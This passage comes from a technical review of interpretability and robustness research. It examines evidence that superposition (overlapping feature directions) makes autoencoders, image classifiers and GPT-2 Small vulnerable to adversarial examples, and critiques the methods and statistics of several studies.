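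Such pairs can cause errors in the tools researchers use on larger networks. The sparse autoencoders in that work often learned one direction for both features of a pair. Their units could respond only to the positive side of a direction, so the autoencoders missed the other feature, even though the geometry seemed to match that feature almost perfectly.

The data also affects which features overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions, while features that always occur together get orthogonal ones if there is room. In a model with ten dimensions and two groups of ten co-occurring features, the directions within each group were nearly orthogonal. An input that activates only one group so causes little interference among its active features, but an attacker can combine features from both groups.

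If a model has too few dimensions, it can merge two co-occurring features into one direction and no longer distinguish them. Given an input containing only one of them at strength 1, a model without a bias would output both at about half strength. This false association occurs on an unaltered input, but it results from a correlation in the training data as well as the lack of dimensions.

### Attacks on the autoencoder

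Elhage and colleagues calculated the best L2 attack on each feature, limited to 10% of the average input length, and used the most harmful one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a model without superposition.

Much of the close match between vulnerability and features per dimension follows from the algebra, because an attack's squared effect on evenly spread directions grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension. The experiment, unlike the algebra, also shows that ordinary training produces overlapping feature directions and that the learned bias and the ReLU don't block the attack.

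Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment using 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models with densities ranging from 1 down to 0.1, and again limited attacks to 10% of the average input length. With the 2022 style of attack, vulnerability and features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 30 models lie along a single curve produced by changing the sparsity, and any two quantities that rise steadily along such a curve will be highly correlated.

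The 2022 attack targets one output, so it may damage the whole reconstruction less than an attack that considers all the outputs. For their main results, Gorton and Lewis used a gradient attack that raises the total error. They added a little noise to the input so that the ReLUs would not hide the gradient, then took a single gradient step. Vulnerability again increased with superposition, except for a clear dip where the features formed antipodal pairs.

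They leave the dip unexplained, but it may come from the change in the data. Suppose an attacker has a budget of 0.1 against an antipodal pair, and we measure error against the original values. If only one feature is active, with a value of 0.8, the attack can add 0.02 to the squared error. If the other is also active, with a value of 0.3, the first output is already too low, and pushing it lower adds about 0.10, roughly five times as much. In the models of Gorton and Lewis, antipodal pairs dominate as density falls from about 0.59 to 0.25, and the chance that both members of a pair are active falls from 35% to 6%. Vulnerability could therefore fall even if the directions stayed the same, then rise again when positive overlaps appear at higher sparsity. Testing one fixed W at several densities would show whether this is the reason.

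The same problem affects the whole comparison, because every change in sparsity also changes the inputs. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge this but argue that it should make them underestimate the effect of superposition, because fewer ReLUs let the attack through when fewer features are active. Their choice of attack budget also favors an underestimate. The budget is ten percent of the average input length, which is about 0.58 at a density of 1 but 0.18 at a density of 0.1, so the sparsest models faced much smaller attacks.

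Those arguments are plausible for the amount of error an attack adds. They are weaker if one compares the error under attack with the error on clean inputs, because sparse inputs are easier to reconstruct. The web version of the 2022 work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, contains a similar warning that losses at different sparsities measure performance on different tasks.

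### Training the autoencoder to resist attacks

Adversarial training can avoid this problem because it allows a comparison between two models trained on features of the same sparsity. Elhage and colleagues tried it briefly in 2022, attacking one random feature at a time. The training reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition completely took attacks as large as 80% of the input length.

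Gorton and Lewis tested this more thoroughly. They trained a second set of models for 150,000 steps over the same range of densities, weighting clean and attacked inputs equally. At a given density, these models had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones and were less vulnerable to attack. In one pair that they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice the mean overlap of the one trained on attacks.

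They also traced which feature overlaps the attacks used in that pair of models. Clean inputs activated only a few features in either model, with little interference. The attacks activated many mutually interfering features at once in the ordinary model, but the robust model's activity stayed nearly as sparse as on clean inputs. This is good evidence that the attacks work through overlap in these models, because they observed the interference directly instead of relying on a correlation between two totals.

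In the reverse test, many of the robust models were unexpectedly harder to attack than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of overlap are more vulnerable than others, even when the total overlap is the same. Adversarial training may also change the biases, which affect how much interference passes through the ReLU but aren't counted in features per dimension.

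A lower value of the measure doesn't always mean fewer features, either. If training shortened every feature vector by 10%, features per dimension would fall by 19%, even though the number of features and the angles between their vectors stayed the same. One has to count the features to find out whether adversarial training removes them.

### Which features adversarial training removes

Elimadi (2026) made that count in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using the same 100 features and 20 dimensions. He counted a feature as dropped if the vector representing it was shorter than 0.01. When the features were equally important, the adversarially trained models dropped more of them than the ordinary models did at all four sparsity levels tested, from 0.78 to 0.90. He chose this range because the difference appears consistently there, so the agreement among the four levels is not independent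 support. He reports that both kinds of model drop most features at sparsities of 0.7 and below and keep every feature at 0.98 and above.

The threshold for counting a feature as kept is also low. A feature whose direction has length 0.05 counts, although projecting onto that direction recovers only 0.25% of the feature's value. The count can therefore miss features that a model has almost dropped.

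Elimadi then asked which features disappear. He drew on the theory that image classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, which are useful for prediction but can be disrupted by small changes to the input. He labelled 30 of the 100 features robust and multiplied their values by 6.0. He labelled the other 70 non-robust and multiplied their values by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 features at every sparsity level. Ordinary training removed none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90.

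The perfect match is unsurprising given the amplitudes. In Elimadi's data, active features take values between S and 1 before this scaling, so at a sparsity of 0.90 an active non-robust feature has a value of about 0.19. The attack budget is about 0.94, which is 10% of the average input length, and the strong features mostly determine that length. An attack is therefore about five times as large as the value of an active non-robust feature, and nearly eight times as large at a sparsity of 0.78.

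Dropping the weak features also adds little error. At a sparsity of 0.90, dropping all 70 and outputting their averages adds only about 0.23 to the expected squared error. Keeping them would put 100 features into 20 dimensions instead of 30 features. If all the directions had length one and were evenly spread, the attack could add about 4.4 to the squared error of one readout with 100 features and about 1.3 with 30. Trained models won't match these figures exactly, but the difference is large enough that a model trained to reduce squared error under attack should drop the weak features.

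The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce overlap by discarding weak features, but not that it selects features for being non-robust in any other sense. The model has no labels to predict, and Elimadi calls the setup an approximation of the theory. Varying the ratio between the two amplitudes would show at what point training starts to discard the weak features. A stronger test would use features of equal amplitude that differ in how easily an attacker can change them.

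Elimadi also argues that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps, but his printed formula doesn't measure overlaps between features. It calculates WWᵀ, which with his dimensions is a 20 × 20 matrix comparing hidden units. The overlaps between the 100 features are in WᵀW. He may have used WᵀW and misprinted the formula, because he then averages over kept and dropped features, which requires one value per feature. The text doesn't confirm which matrix he used.

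Even with the right matrix, the sum of signed overlaps reveals little about how the features are arranged. Whenever a group of unit directions sums to zero, each direction's overlaps with the others add up to −1, because its overlap with itself is 1. Elimadi took totals near −1 for the kept features as a sign of antipodal pairs, but triangles and pentagons also give −1. Adding the squared overlaps would distinguish them, giving 1 for a pair, 0.5 for a triangle and 1.5 for a pentagon.

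The measurement is also taken after the model has dropped the features. A direction shorter than 0.01 barely interferes with anything, and rescaling it to length one makes its overlaps look larger than they are. These values can't show how much interference the feature would have caused if the model had kept it.

### From the autoencoder to other networks

The two kinds of experiment are good evidence that superposition contributes to vulnerability in this autoencoder. Models with more superposition are generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduces superposition even when the sparsity stays the same. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI have reproduced parts of the 2022 work on how superposition forms, according to comments published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Their replications cover the geometry but not the attack result, which Gorton and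 Lewis reproduced.

It is harder to judge how far the finding extends. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition, and perhaps its link to adversarial examples, would probably generalize to real networks, but they were much less confident about the exact shapes. The antipodal dip depends on one of those shapes, so there is little reason to expect the same dip in an image classifier. Gorton and Lewis could run only the adversarial-training half of their test on ResNet18, a real image network.

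The task is also unusual because the attacker changes the feature values themselves, so even a perfect autoencoder's output would change by exactly as much as its input. Only the extra change caused by overlap is evidence of interference. In a classifier, that extra change may be too small to alter the label.

In classifiers, one can also test the effect of superposition by keeping a layer's width fixed and increasing the number of features it has to represent, which is a cleaner test than changing the sparsity. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that accuracy under attack fell steadily in small classifiers as the number of features rose.

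## Image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer

Researchers can force the class directions in a classifier to overlap by making its last hidden layer narrower than the number of classes. Stevinson and colleagues built artificial classifiers and image networks of this kind. They treated the classes as the features, which leaves out whatever the networks store in earlier layers.

### The best attack on a linear bottleneck

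The simplest version has two linear steps. An encoder E turns the input x into an activation vector with m entries, and the score of each class c is a projection of that vector:

h = Ex

z_c = w_c · h

The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it currently picks class s, and an attacker wants class t. A change δ to the input moves h by Eδ, so the gap between the two scores, z_t − z_s, changes by

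(w_t − w_s) · Eδ = δ · Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Among all changes of a given length, this product is largest when δ points the same way as the vector it is multiplied by. The best attack is therefore

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

This is the rule mentioned earlier, in which each input number changes in proportion to its direction's overlap with w_t − w_s.

Suppose input i is the evidence for class i, and the encoder represents it along w_i, the same direction the classifier uses to score that class. The attack's weight on input i is then w_i · w_t − w_i · w_s. If the class directions are orthogonal, this weight is zero for every bystander, meaning any class other than the correct class s and the target t. If they overlap, the attacker also gains by changing the evidence for bystanders.

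### Five classes in a plane

A network trained to separate five classes in a two-dimensional layer plausibly ends up with class directions roughly 72 degrees apart. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) presents the hypothesis that classes in such layers move toward equal spacing, and its experiments included training a network on the ten handwritten digits with a two-dimensional last layer.

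The input has a value of 1 for class 1 and 0 for the others. The attacker wants the classifier to label it class 2.

| Class | Attack weight | Change needed to reach the boundary | Input at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (source) | −0.69 | −0.14 | 0.86 |
| 2 (target) | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.12 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

The largest changes are to the evidence for classes 3 and 5, which make up about 72% of the squared length of the attack. Class 3 lies next to class 2, the target, and far from class 1, the source, so adding evidence for it raises the target's score and lowers the source's. Adding evidence for class 5 would do the reverse, so the attacker subtracts it. Class 4 is equally far from both, so changing the evidence for it doesn't help the attack.

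The total change has length 0.37. Beyond that, the classifier outputs "class 2", although class 1 still has by far the largest input value, so the true label is unchanged. With five orthogonal classes, the attacker would need a change of length 0.71, and the input at the boundary would contain 0.5 of class 1 and 0.5 of class 2. Orthogonal classes are therefore immune to adversarial examples here, because any attack that crosses the boundary turns the input into a true example of class 2.

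The drop from 0.71 to 0.37 is a factor of 1.90. The √(n/m) gain derived earlier accounts for a factor of 1.58, and the remaining factor of 1.20 arises because neighbouring classes are less than 90° apart.

One input value in the example is negative, which might not be allowed. If values can't go below zero, the attacker drops class 5 and the required change rises to about 0.47, still well under 0.71.

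### Trained classifiers with artificial inputs

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a task much like the example. Each class has its own block of input numbers, and the correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. That rule also gives the correct label for an attacked input, so they could count an attack as successful only when it changed the prediction but not the correct label. The networks could use different directions to write and read each class, but after training the two directions were nearly the same.

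The cosine similarity between gradient attacks on these networks and the predicted best attack was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. In another test, training kept one class's direction orthogonal to all the others. Attacks between two other classes did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

These results are less impressive than they sound. In a linear network, the gradient of the gap z_t − z_s is Eᵀ(w_t − w_s) everywhere, so an attack that follows gradients can hardly move in any other direction. A replication found the same match when there were as many dimensions as classes, but the attacks failed even though they pointed in the best direction. Alignment with the formula therefore indicates an attack's direction but not whether it will work.

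The replication also added a baseline missing from the original comparison, the cosine between the best attack and random perturbations that succeed. Random perturbations in general have a cosine near zero with the best attack, but successful ones tend to point partly in its direction. Their average cosine was 0.64 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.43 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.21 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Gradient attacks, which the replicators ran past the first change of prediction, reached 1.00 in all three cases.

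The success rates are much better evidence for the role of overlap. With as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned orthogonal directions, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial example at any budget. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) fell steeply:

| Classes per dimension | Original, m = 2 | Replication, m = 2 | Original, m = 5 | Replication, m = 5 |
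|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The replicators trained for 20,000 steps instead of the original 5,000 and used a stronger attack, so the two sets of numbers shouldn't match exactly. Some entries in the top row fall short of the 100% that perfect immunity would give. The learned directions were probably not quite orthogonal in some runs, which is enough to change the predicted class of an input whose two largest sums are nearly equal.

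Each column has a fixed width and varies only the number of classes, so the differences within a column can't be due to a smaller layer being weaker. In an earlier set of runs with two dimensions, increasing the number of classes from two to eight lowered robust accuracy from 100% to 56% at one budget. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed above 99%, so the networks were not failing at the task. More classes also produce more near-ties, but near-ties alone can't create an adversarial example when the same rule determines the label before and after the attack. Overlap is therefore sufficient to cause the vulnerability in this setting.

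### Why an attack on one model works on another

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input designed to fool one network also fools another that the attacker has never seen. The formula offers an explanation. Suppose a second model has the same arrangement of directions as the first, but rotated. In symbols, its encoder is QE and its class directions are Qw_c, where Q is a rotation or reflection. Its best attack is

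(QE)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = EᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

because QᵀQ is the identity. The rotation disappears, so the two models have exactly the same best attack even though their weights may look nothing alike. What matters is the angles between directions, and those are unchanged.

Whether separately trained networks learn the same angles depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues compared three kinds of input. When classes were active independently, the arrangement varied from run to run and about 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and each tended to be active together with its neighbours, there was essentially one good arrangement, so 98% transferred. For 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the similarity of the learned arrangements across these three kinds of input rose in the same order, from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92.

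This explains transfer well in the artificial task. In image networks, the arrangement of classes seems to depend on which ones the classifier confuses. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, consistently placed cats near dogs across runs. But when the researchers started from a network pretrained on millions of other images, accuracy came close to 100%, the classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between runs. If shared class geometry were the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these more accurate networks. This prediction is worth testing because it would distinguish this explanation from one in which networks share fragile patterns in the pixels.

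Earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 also found that attacks transferred between networks more often as the narrow layer shrank. This result is harder to interpret, because a network that is easy to fool will be fooled by more attacks of every kind, including those made for other networks.

### Image networks

For the main image experiments, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them with the architecture used in language models. They inserted a linear layer before the final scores that reduces the representation to m numbers. They trained the whole network together and repeated each setting with five random seeds. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and STL-10 with ten classes each, CIFAR-100 with a hundred, and Tiny ImageNet with two hundred. They varied m from a fifth of the number of classes up to the full number.

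An image has no input number per class, so the formula can't be compared with the pixels directly. Instead, they compared two lists of changes in class scores. One list gives each class's overlap with w_t − w_s, which is how the scores would change if an attacker could push h straight from source to target. The other gives the score changes that a real attack on the pixels produced. They left the source and target out of both lists and calculated the correlation over the bystander classes.

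On CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 2/255 of its range, the correlation was 0.89 in two dimensions, 0.81 in three, 0.59 in five and 0.16 in ten. So in narrow layers, the bystander scores change much as the class overlaps predict.

In the vision transformers, however, clean accuracy also rose with width, from 57.6% in two dimensions to 89.1% in ten, which might have affected the correlation. A second set of experiments mostly removes this concern. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at about 83% at every width, but the correlation still fell from 0.38 in 20 dimensions to 0.15 in 100. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 while accuracy rose only from 94.5% to 97.2%. MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, showed the same trend.

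### How much correlation low dimension produces by itself

Both lists come from multiplying a vector in the narrow layer by the same matrix, R, whose rows are the class directions. The first list is R(w_t − w_s), and the second is RΔh, where Δh is the change the attack caused in h. Two vectors can differ in only a few ways in two dimensions, so some correlation is bound to appear.

The amount is easy to estimate if the n class directions are evenly spread. Multiplying by R then preserves angles, since

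(Ra) · (Rb) = (n/m)(a · b)

If the directions also sum to zero, the correlation between the two lists is the cosine of the angle between w_t − w_s and Δh. This cosine is positive for any attack that raises the target relative to the source. If Δh is otherwise random, the average cosine is 2/π, or 0.64, in two dimensions and roughly 0.8/√m in m dimensions.

| Width as a share of classes | CIFAR-10, budget 2/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Random, 10 classes | CIFAR-100, budget 2/255 | Random, 100 classes |
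|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

The random columns are approximate because they don't account for removing the source and target from the lists. For ten evenly spaced classes in a plane, accounting for this gives values between 0.58 and 0.69, depending on the pair. The random columns also understate the values expected by chance, because in a successful attack the target must score higher than every other class, not only the source.

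Low dimension alone would produce much of the correlation measured on CIFAR-10, and most of its decline with width. At the larger budget, the measured values exceed the random ones by only 0.04 to 0.14. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the vision transformers' correlations are more than three times the random values at every width, so the attacks follow the class directions much more closely than chance. ResNet-50's correlations on CIFAR-100 are about twice the random values.

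Even a correlation far above chance would not show that overlap makes the network fragile. Let J be the matrix that says how small pixel changes move h, which depends on all the earlier layers. A small gradient attack with an L2 budget changes the pixels by an amount proportional to Jᵀ(w_t − w_s), so

Δh ∝ JJᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The inner product of this with w_t − w_s is the squared length of Jᵀ(w_t − w_s), which is never negative. The attack therefore tends toward the class difference in any network, whatever makes the network fragile. Even if the earlier layers turn tiny pixel changes into large movements of h and the last layer only passes these on, the bystander scores will still shift according to their overlaps. So the fact that the overlaps shape the attack does not show how much they contribute to its success. Shi and colleagues similarly note that the attack formula alone does not establish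 superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

### Does narrowing the layer make image networks more fragile?

If overlap between classes caused the vulnerability, attacks should succeed more often as overlap increases. The vision transformers on CIFAR-10 are a fairly direct test of this. The corruption column gives accuracy on images with blur, noise, weather and similar effects, and the "surviving" column gives robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

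| Width | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 2/255 | Surviving | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% | 77.2% |

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that a general loss of capacity does not explain why narrow networks are vulnerable to adversarial attack. As the layer narrows, accuracy on corrupted images tracks clean accuracy, but accuracy under adversarial attack is low at every width.

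That seems right, but the flat column is just as hard to explain by overlap. Judging by the other two architectures, going from ten dimensions to two raises the average overlap between classes about fivefold, yet the attacks do not become more effective. A slightly larger share of correctly classified images survives attack when the layer is narrowest. With ten dimensions, where ten classes can be orthogonal, attacks still defeat about 85% of the network's correct answers, whereas the artificial classifiers were immune.

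The flat column does not clearly refute the hypothesis, because so few correct answers survive at this budget that a real difference might not show, and because the earlier layers were trained jointly with the narrow one and could have compensated. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers froze a trained vision transformer and trained only the narrow layer on top of it. With a budget of 0.01 per pixel, the share of correct answers that survived rose with width, from 62% in two dimensions to 82% in ten.

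That looks like the predicted effect, but freezing the earlier layers makes it harder to interpret. The narrow layer has to discard information that the rest of the network still supplies, and clean accuracy fell from 81% to 54%. Many of the images it still classified correctly must have been close calls, which any disturbance could flip. Dividing by clean accuracy doesn't correct for these, because it only removes images that were already wrong. When the researchers fed the same attacked images to the original network without the narrow layer, its scores moved in similar proportions, but most of its answers stayed the same. This is consistent with the narrow layer reducing the safety margin against disturbances that the earlier layers let through anyway.

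An appendix to an older paper, *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018), reports the opposite trend. Standard classifiers of handwritten digits became less robust as a bottleneck widened from 16 to 128 dimensions. Ten classes fit easily into any of these widths, so overlap between classes can't explain the trend. Width evidently affects robustness in some other way too, and an experiment that varies width will measure that effect along with any effect of overlap.

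### Networks whose classes barely overlap

Research on neural collapse provides a cleaner comparison. Late in training, the activation vectors of each class tend to gather around one point, and these points spread out as evenly as possible. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) explains that the points form a regular simplex, the generalization of an equilateral triangle, if an m-dimensional layer has at most m + 1 classes to represent. With more classes, the points form other figures. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) found in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* that the directions then maximize the smallest margin between any one class and the rest.

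In a simplex of ten classes, every pair has an overlap of −1/9. This overlap is harmless because each bystander overlaps equally with the source and the target, so w_i · (w_t − w_s) is zero and the attacker cannot exploit the bystanders. With this arrangement in the linear classifier from the start of the section, the gap between two scores is always 10/9 of the gap between the two input values, so the prediction is always correct and no adversarial example exists.

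Real networks whose classes have collapsed to a simplex can still be fragile. Su, Zhang and Tsilivis (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked such networks and found that small perturbations made examples "leap" from one corner of the simplex to another. Networks trained to resist attacks also formed simplices, for both clean and attacked images, so fragile and robust networks can have much the same class geometry. They also found that earlier layers kept attacked images in reliable simplices when later layers did not, which suggests that the damage builds up as the signal passes through the network.

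Neural collapse also explains why overlap and width are nearly the same variable in the narrow-layer experiments. If training spreads the classes evenly, the number of classes and the width almost completely determine the average overlap. Ten directions at 36-degree steps in a plane have a mean absolute overlap of 0.61, and Stevinson and colleagues measured an interference of 0.60 for ResNet-50 in two dimensions. For 100 evenly spread classes in 20 dimensions, the expected and measured values are both 0.16. Separating the effects of overlap and width would require networks of equal width with different overlaps. One way to get them would be to fix the class directions in advance, orthogonal in one network and closer together in another, and train everything else as usual.

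### Weight decay and effective dimension

Very few people insert a two-dimensional layer into a classifier, so the relevance of all this depends partly on whether ordinary layers behave as if they were narrow. A layer's width is only an upper limit on the number of dimensions it uses. One way to count the dimensions in use is

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance of the activations along the i-th of m perpendicular axes, chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others. If the variance is equal everywhere, the result is m. A ten-dimensional layer with a variance of 1 along four axes and 0.05 along the other six has an effective dimension of only about 4.6.

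Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights, could force classes to overlap even in a layer that looks wide enough to avoid it. Stevinson and colleagues trained their vision transformers with weight decay. When one linear step follows another, as in the narrow layer and the class scores, the smallest penalty for a given combined map is proportional to the sum of that map's singular values, which measure how strongly the map responds along each of its independent directions. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking weak directions to zero, and the classes then have to share the remaining dimensions.

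The ResNet-50 measurements are weak evidence of something like this. With 100 classes in 100 dimensions, the mean absolute overlap was 0.05, whereas a simplex would have 0.01. 100 classes spread evenly in 72 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.05. But similar classes, such as two kinds of tree, may have similar directions, which would raise the average without any loss of dimensions.

Changing the weight decay at a fixed width therefore changes the overlap while keeping the architecture the same, which is an advantage over changing the width. But weight decay acts on every layer, so it also alters how strongly the earlier layers amplify a change in the pixels, and that affects robustness whether or not any classes overlap. A convincing test would report both J and the overlaps. Low-rank accounts of fragility focus on which dimensions a network uses. Stevinson and colleagues add that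 the arrangement of directions inside those dimensions determines which bystanders an attack moves.

### Features in earlier layers, and fragility without overlap

Overlap could still make image networks fragile if it occurs among the unlabelled features of earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues made a first attempt to look there, using sparse autoencoders with 49,152 features on CLIP, a widely used image model whose layers have 768 dimensions. They took images that an attack had caused the model to misclassify and replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. In layers 2, 5 and 8, this corrected only 1% or 2% of the images. In layer 11, it corrected 11% but also caused errors on 14% of the clean images.

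This effect is smaller than one might expect if the attack consisted of many faint contributions, since a reconstruction from a few strong features should discard most of them. The contributions may already have added up to active features by layer 2, or the attack may never have consisted of faint contributions. The results are weak evidence because the autoencoders were trained only on ordinary images and the researchers call the findings exploratory.

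Stevinson and colleagues built a counterexample to show that superposition is not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, though it is sufficient. Their small network adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number P. It learns to represent each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies. These features are orthogonal, so they are not in superposition.

The network answered every ordinary input correctly but was easy to fool. Each number is encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1, and the attacker may change any entry slightly. A gradient attack of length 0.17 was enough to cause an error. An attack written by hand, as a sum of waves at the frequencies the network had learned, worked at a length of 0.22. Changing only one entry required a length of 0.97, and changing all entries equally required 6.20. Attacks didn't transfer at all to networks that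 had learned other frequencies.

The network is vulnerable here because its calculation relies on exact values of the sines and cosines. Training with a method that certifies resistance to small perturbations raised accuracy from 0% to 85% when each entry could be perturbed by up to 0.005. Larger attacks still succeeded, exploiting the same frequencies as before.

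## Adversarial training as a test in ordinary image networks

Most features in an ordinary image network have no labels, and nobody has deliberately narrowed its layers. Researchers cannot set the amount of superposition in the network, but they can make it more robust through adversarial training and then check whether superposition has fallen. If overlap between features makes networks fragile, robust networks should have less overlap.

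This prediction tests the interference explanation only loosely. Even if interference caused a network's fragility, adversarial training could make the network robust without reducing its features per dimension. It could raise thresholds, rearrange overlaps so that they do less harm, or make the early layers amplify pixel changes less. Adversarial training also changes many other things about a network, so a fall in superposition could be a side effect.

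Nobody can directly count the features of a trained image network, so each study measures something that should rise and fall with superposition. Gorton and Lewis measured how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild a network's activations, and concluded that adversarial training reduces superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features and found that adversarial training often increases that number.

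### Robust networks are easier to reconstruct

Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One had been trained normally, and the others had been trained adversarially against L2 attacks of size 1, 3 or 5. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of each network's four main stages and let each autoencoder use only 8, 16 or 32 directions per activation vector. At each limit, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

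They give three reasons why more superposition should make reconstruction worse. The autoencoder has more features to learn, more of them are active on each input, and crowded directions force it either to activate the wrong features or to leave out weak ones. They had no other hypothesis for what could lower the error. They also argue that predicting a surprising result counts in favor of their account, even if someone later finds another explanation.

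Another possible explanation is that robust networks use fewer dimensions. Suppose a layer has no overlapping features and its activations vary along 64 perpendicular directions. An autoencoder that can use only 32 directions at a time can't rebuild them perfectly. If adversarial training confines the activations to 32 of those directions, the same autoencoder's error can fall to zero, although there was no superposition before or after. Gorton and Lewis standardized the activations, which removes differences in scale but not correlations between neurons, so the activations can still lie in fewer dimensions.

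Researchers had already linked adversarial training to lower dimension. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, cite several studies in which it reduced the rank (the number of independent directions) of weight matrices and activations. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that one form of adversarial training lowered the effective dimensionality of ResNet18 by 24% on average. That figure describes the whole model, so it is only indirect evidence about the activations of one layer. Still, someone who knew the research on rank could have predicted Gorton and Lewis's result without considering superposition, so they deserve less credit for it.

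Low rank probably doesn't cause these networks' robustness. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), ResNet-18 networks resisted attacks better when the researchers pushed their weights toward higher rank during adversarial training than when they pushed them toward lower rank or left the rank alone. But even if low rank is only a side effect of adversarial training, it can still lower reconstruction error.

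### A newer test on a language model

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the reconstruction test on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. He trained seven copies further on the same billion tokens, one normally and six while attacking the vectors that represent the input tokens. The autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the most robust copy than for the normally trained one. When all activation vectors were scaled to the same length, the error was about 12% lower.

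Unlike Gorton and Lewis, Elimadi also measured how the variance of the activations was spread over directions, and found that it was more concentrated in a few directions in the robust copies. He takes this as confirmation, independent of any autoencoder, that adversarial training simplifies the model's activations. However, one would expect the same result if the autoencoder's task had become easier for reasons unrelated to overlap.

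His results also give a reason for caution when using reconstruction error to compare networks. Two of the adversarially trained copies were almost equally hard to attack, but their reconstruction errors differed by 0.019, about 70% of the difference between the ordinary copy and the most robust one. The error evidently depends on how the adversarial training was set up as well as on how robust the model became. Concentration doesn't clearly explain the gap between the two copies either, because Elimadi's two measures of it rank them in opposite orders.

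Elimadi also counted the features involved in one task, in which the model has to work out which of two named people is receiving something. Across the test sentences, 1,196 autoencoder features became active in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one. On general text, both autoencoders used practically all of their 12,288 directions, so the lower count isn't evidence that the robust model has fewer features altogether.

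### Active features under attack

If attacks work through interference, they should make many features appear active at once, as they did in the small models. Gorton and Lewis checked this in ResNet18 by counting active features on 100,000 images for each condition.

| Part of the network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
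| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD, a multi-step attack, nearly triples the number of active features in the last stage. FGSM, a single-step attack, raises it by less than 2%, although it has a larger effect than PGD in the first layer. Gorton and Lewis suggest that PGD is better at exploiting interference that builds up through the layers, and note that it is also the stronger attack.

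The FGSM result complicates their argument. FGSM is a one-step attack, and such attacks fool ordinary image classifiers often enough that researchers have used them for years. If FGSM fooled this network on many of the images, then an adversarial example doesn't require a large increase in the number of active features in the last stage. An attack could instead replace the features of a cat with those of a dog and leave the total unchanged. If FGSM mostly failed, the small increases in its row have little bearing on adversarial examples. The averages combine successful and failed attacks, so they don't distinguish between these possibilities. Measuring the two groups separately would be an easy improvement.

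FGSM doesn't refute the interference account either. In the linear calculation from the theory section, the best attack changes almost every feature by a tiny amount, and an autoencoder that ignores weak activations would miss most of those changes.

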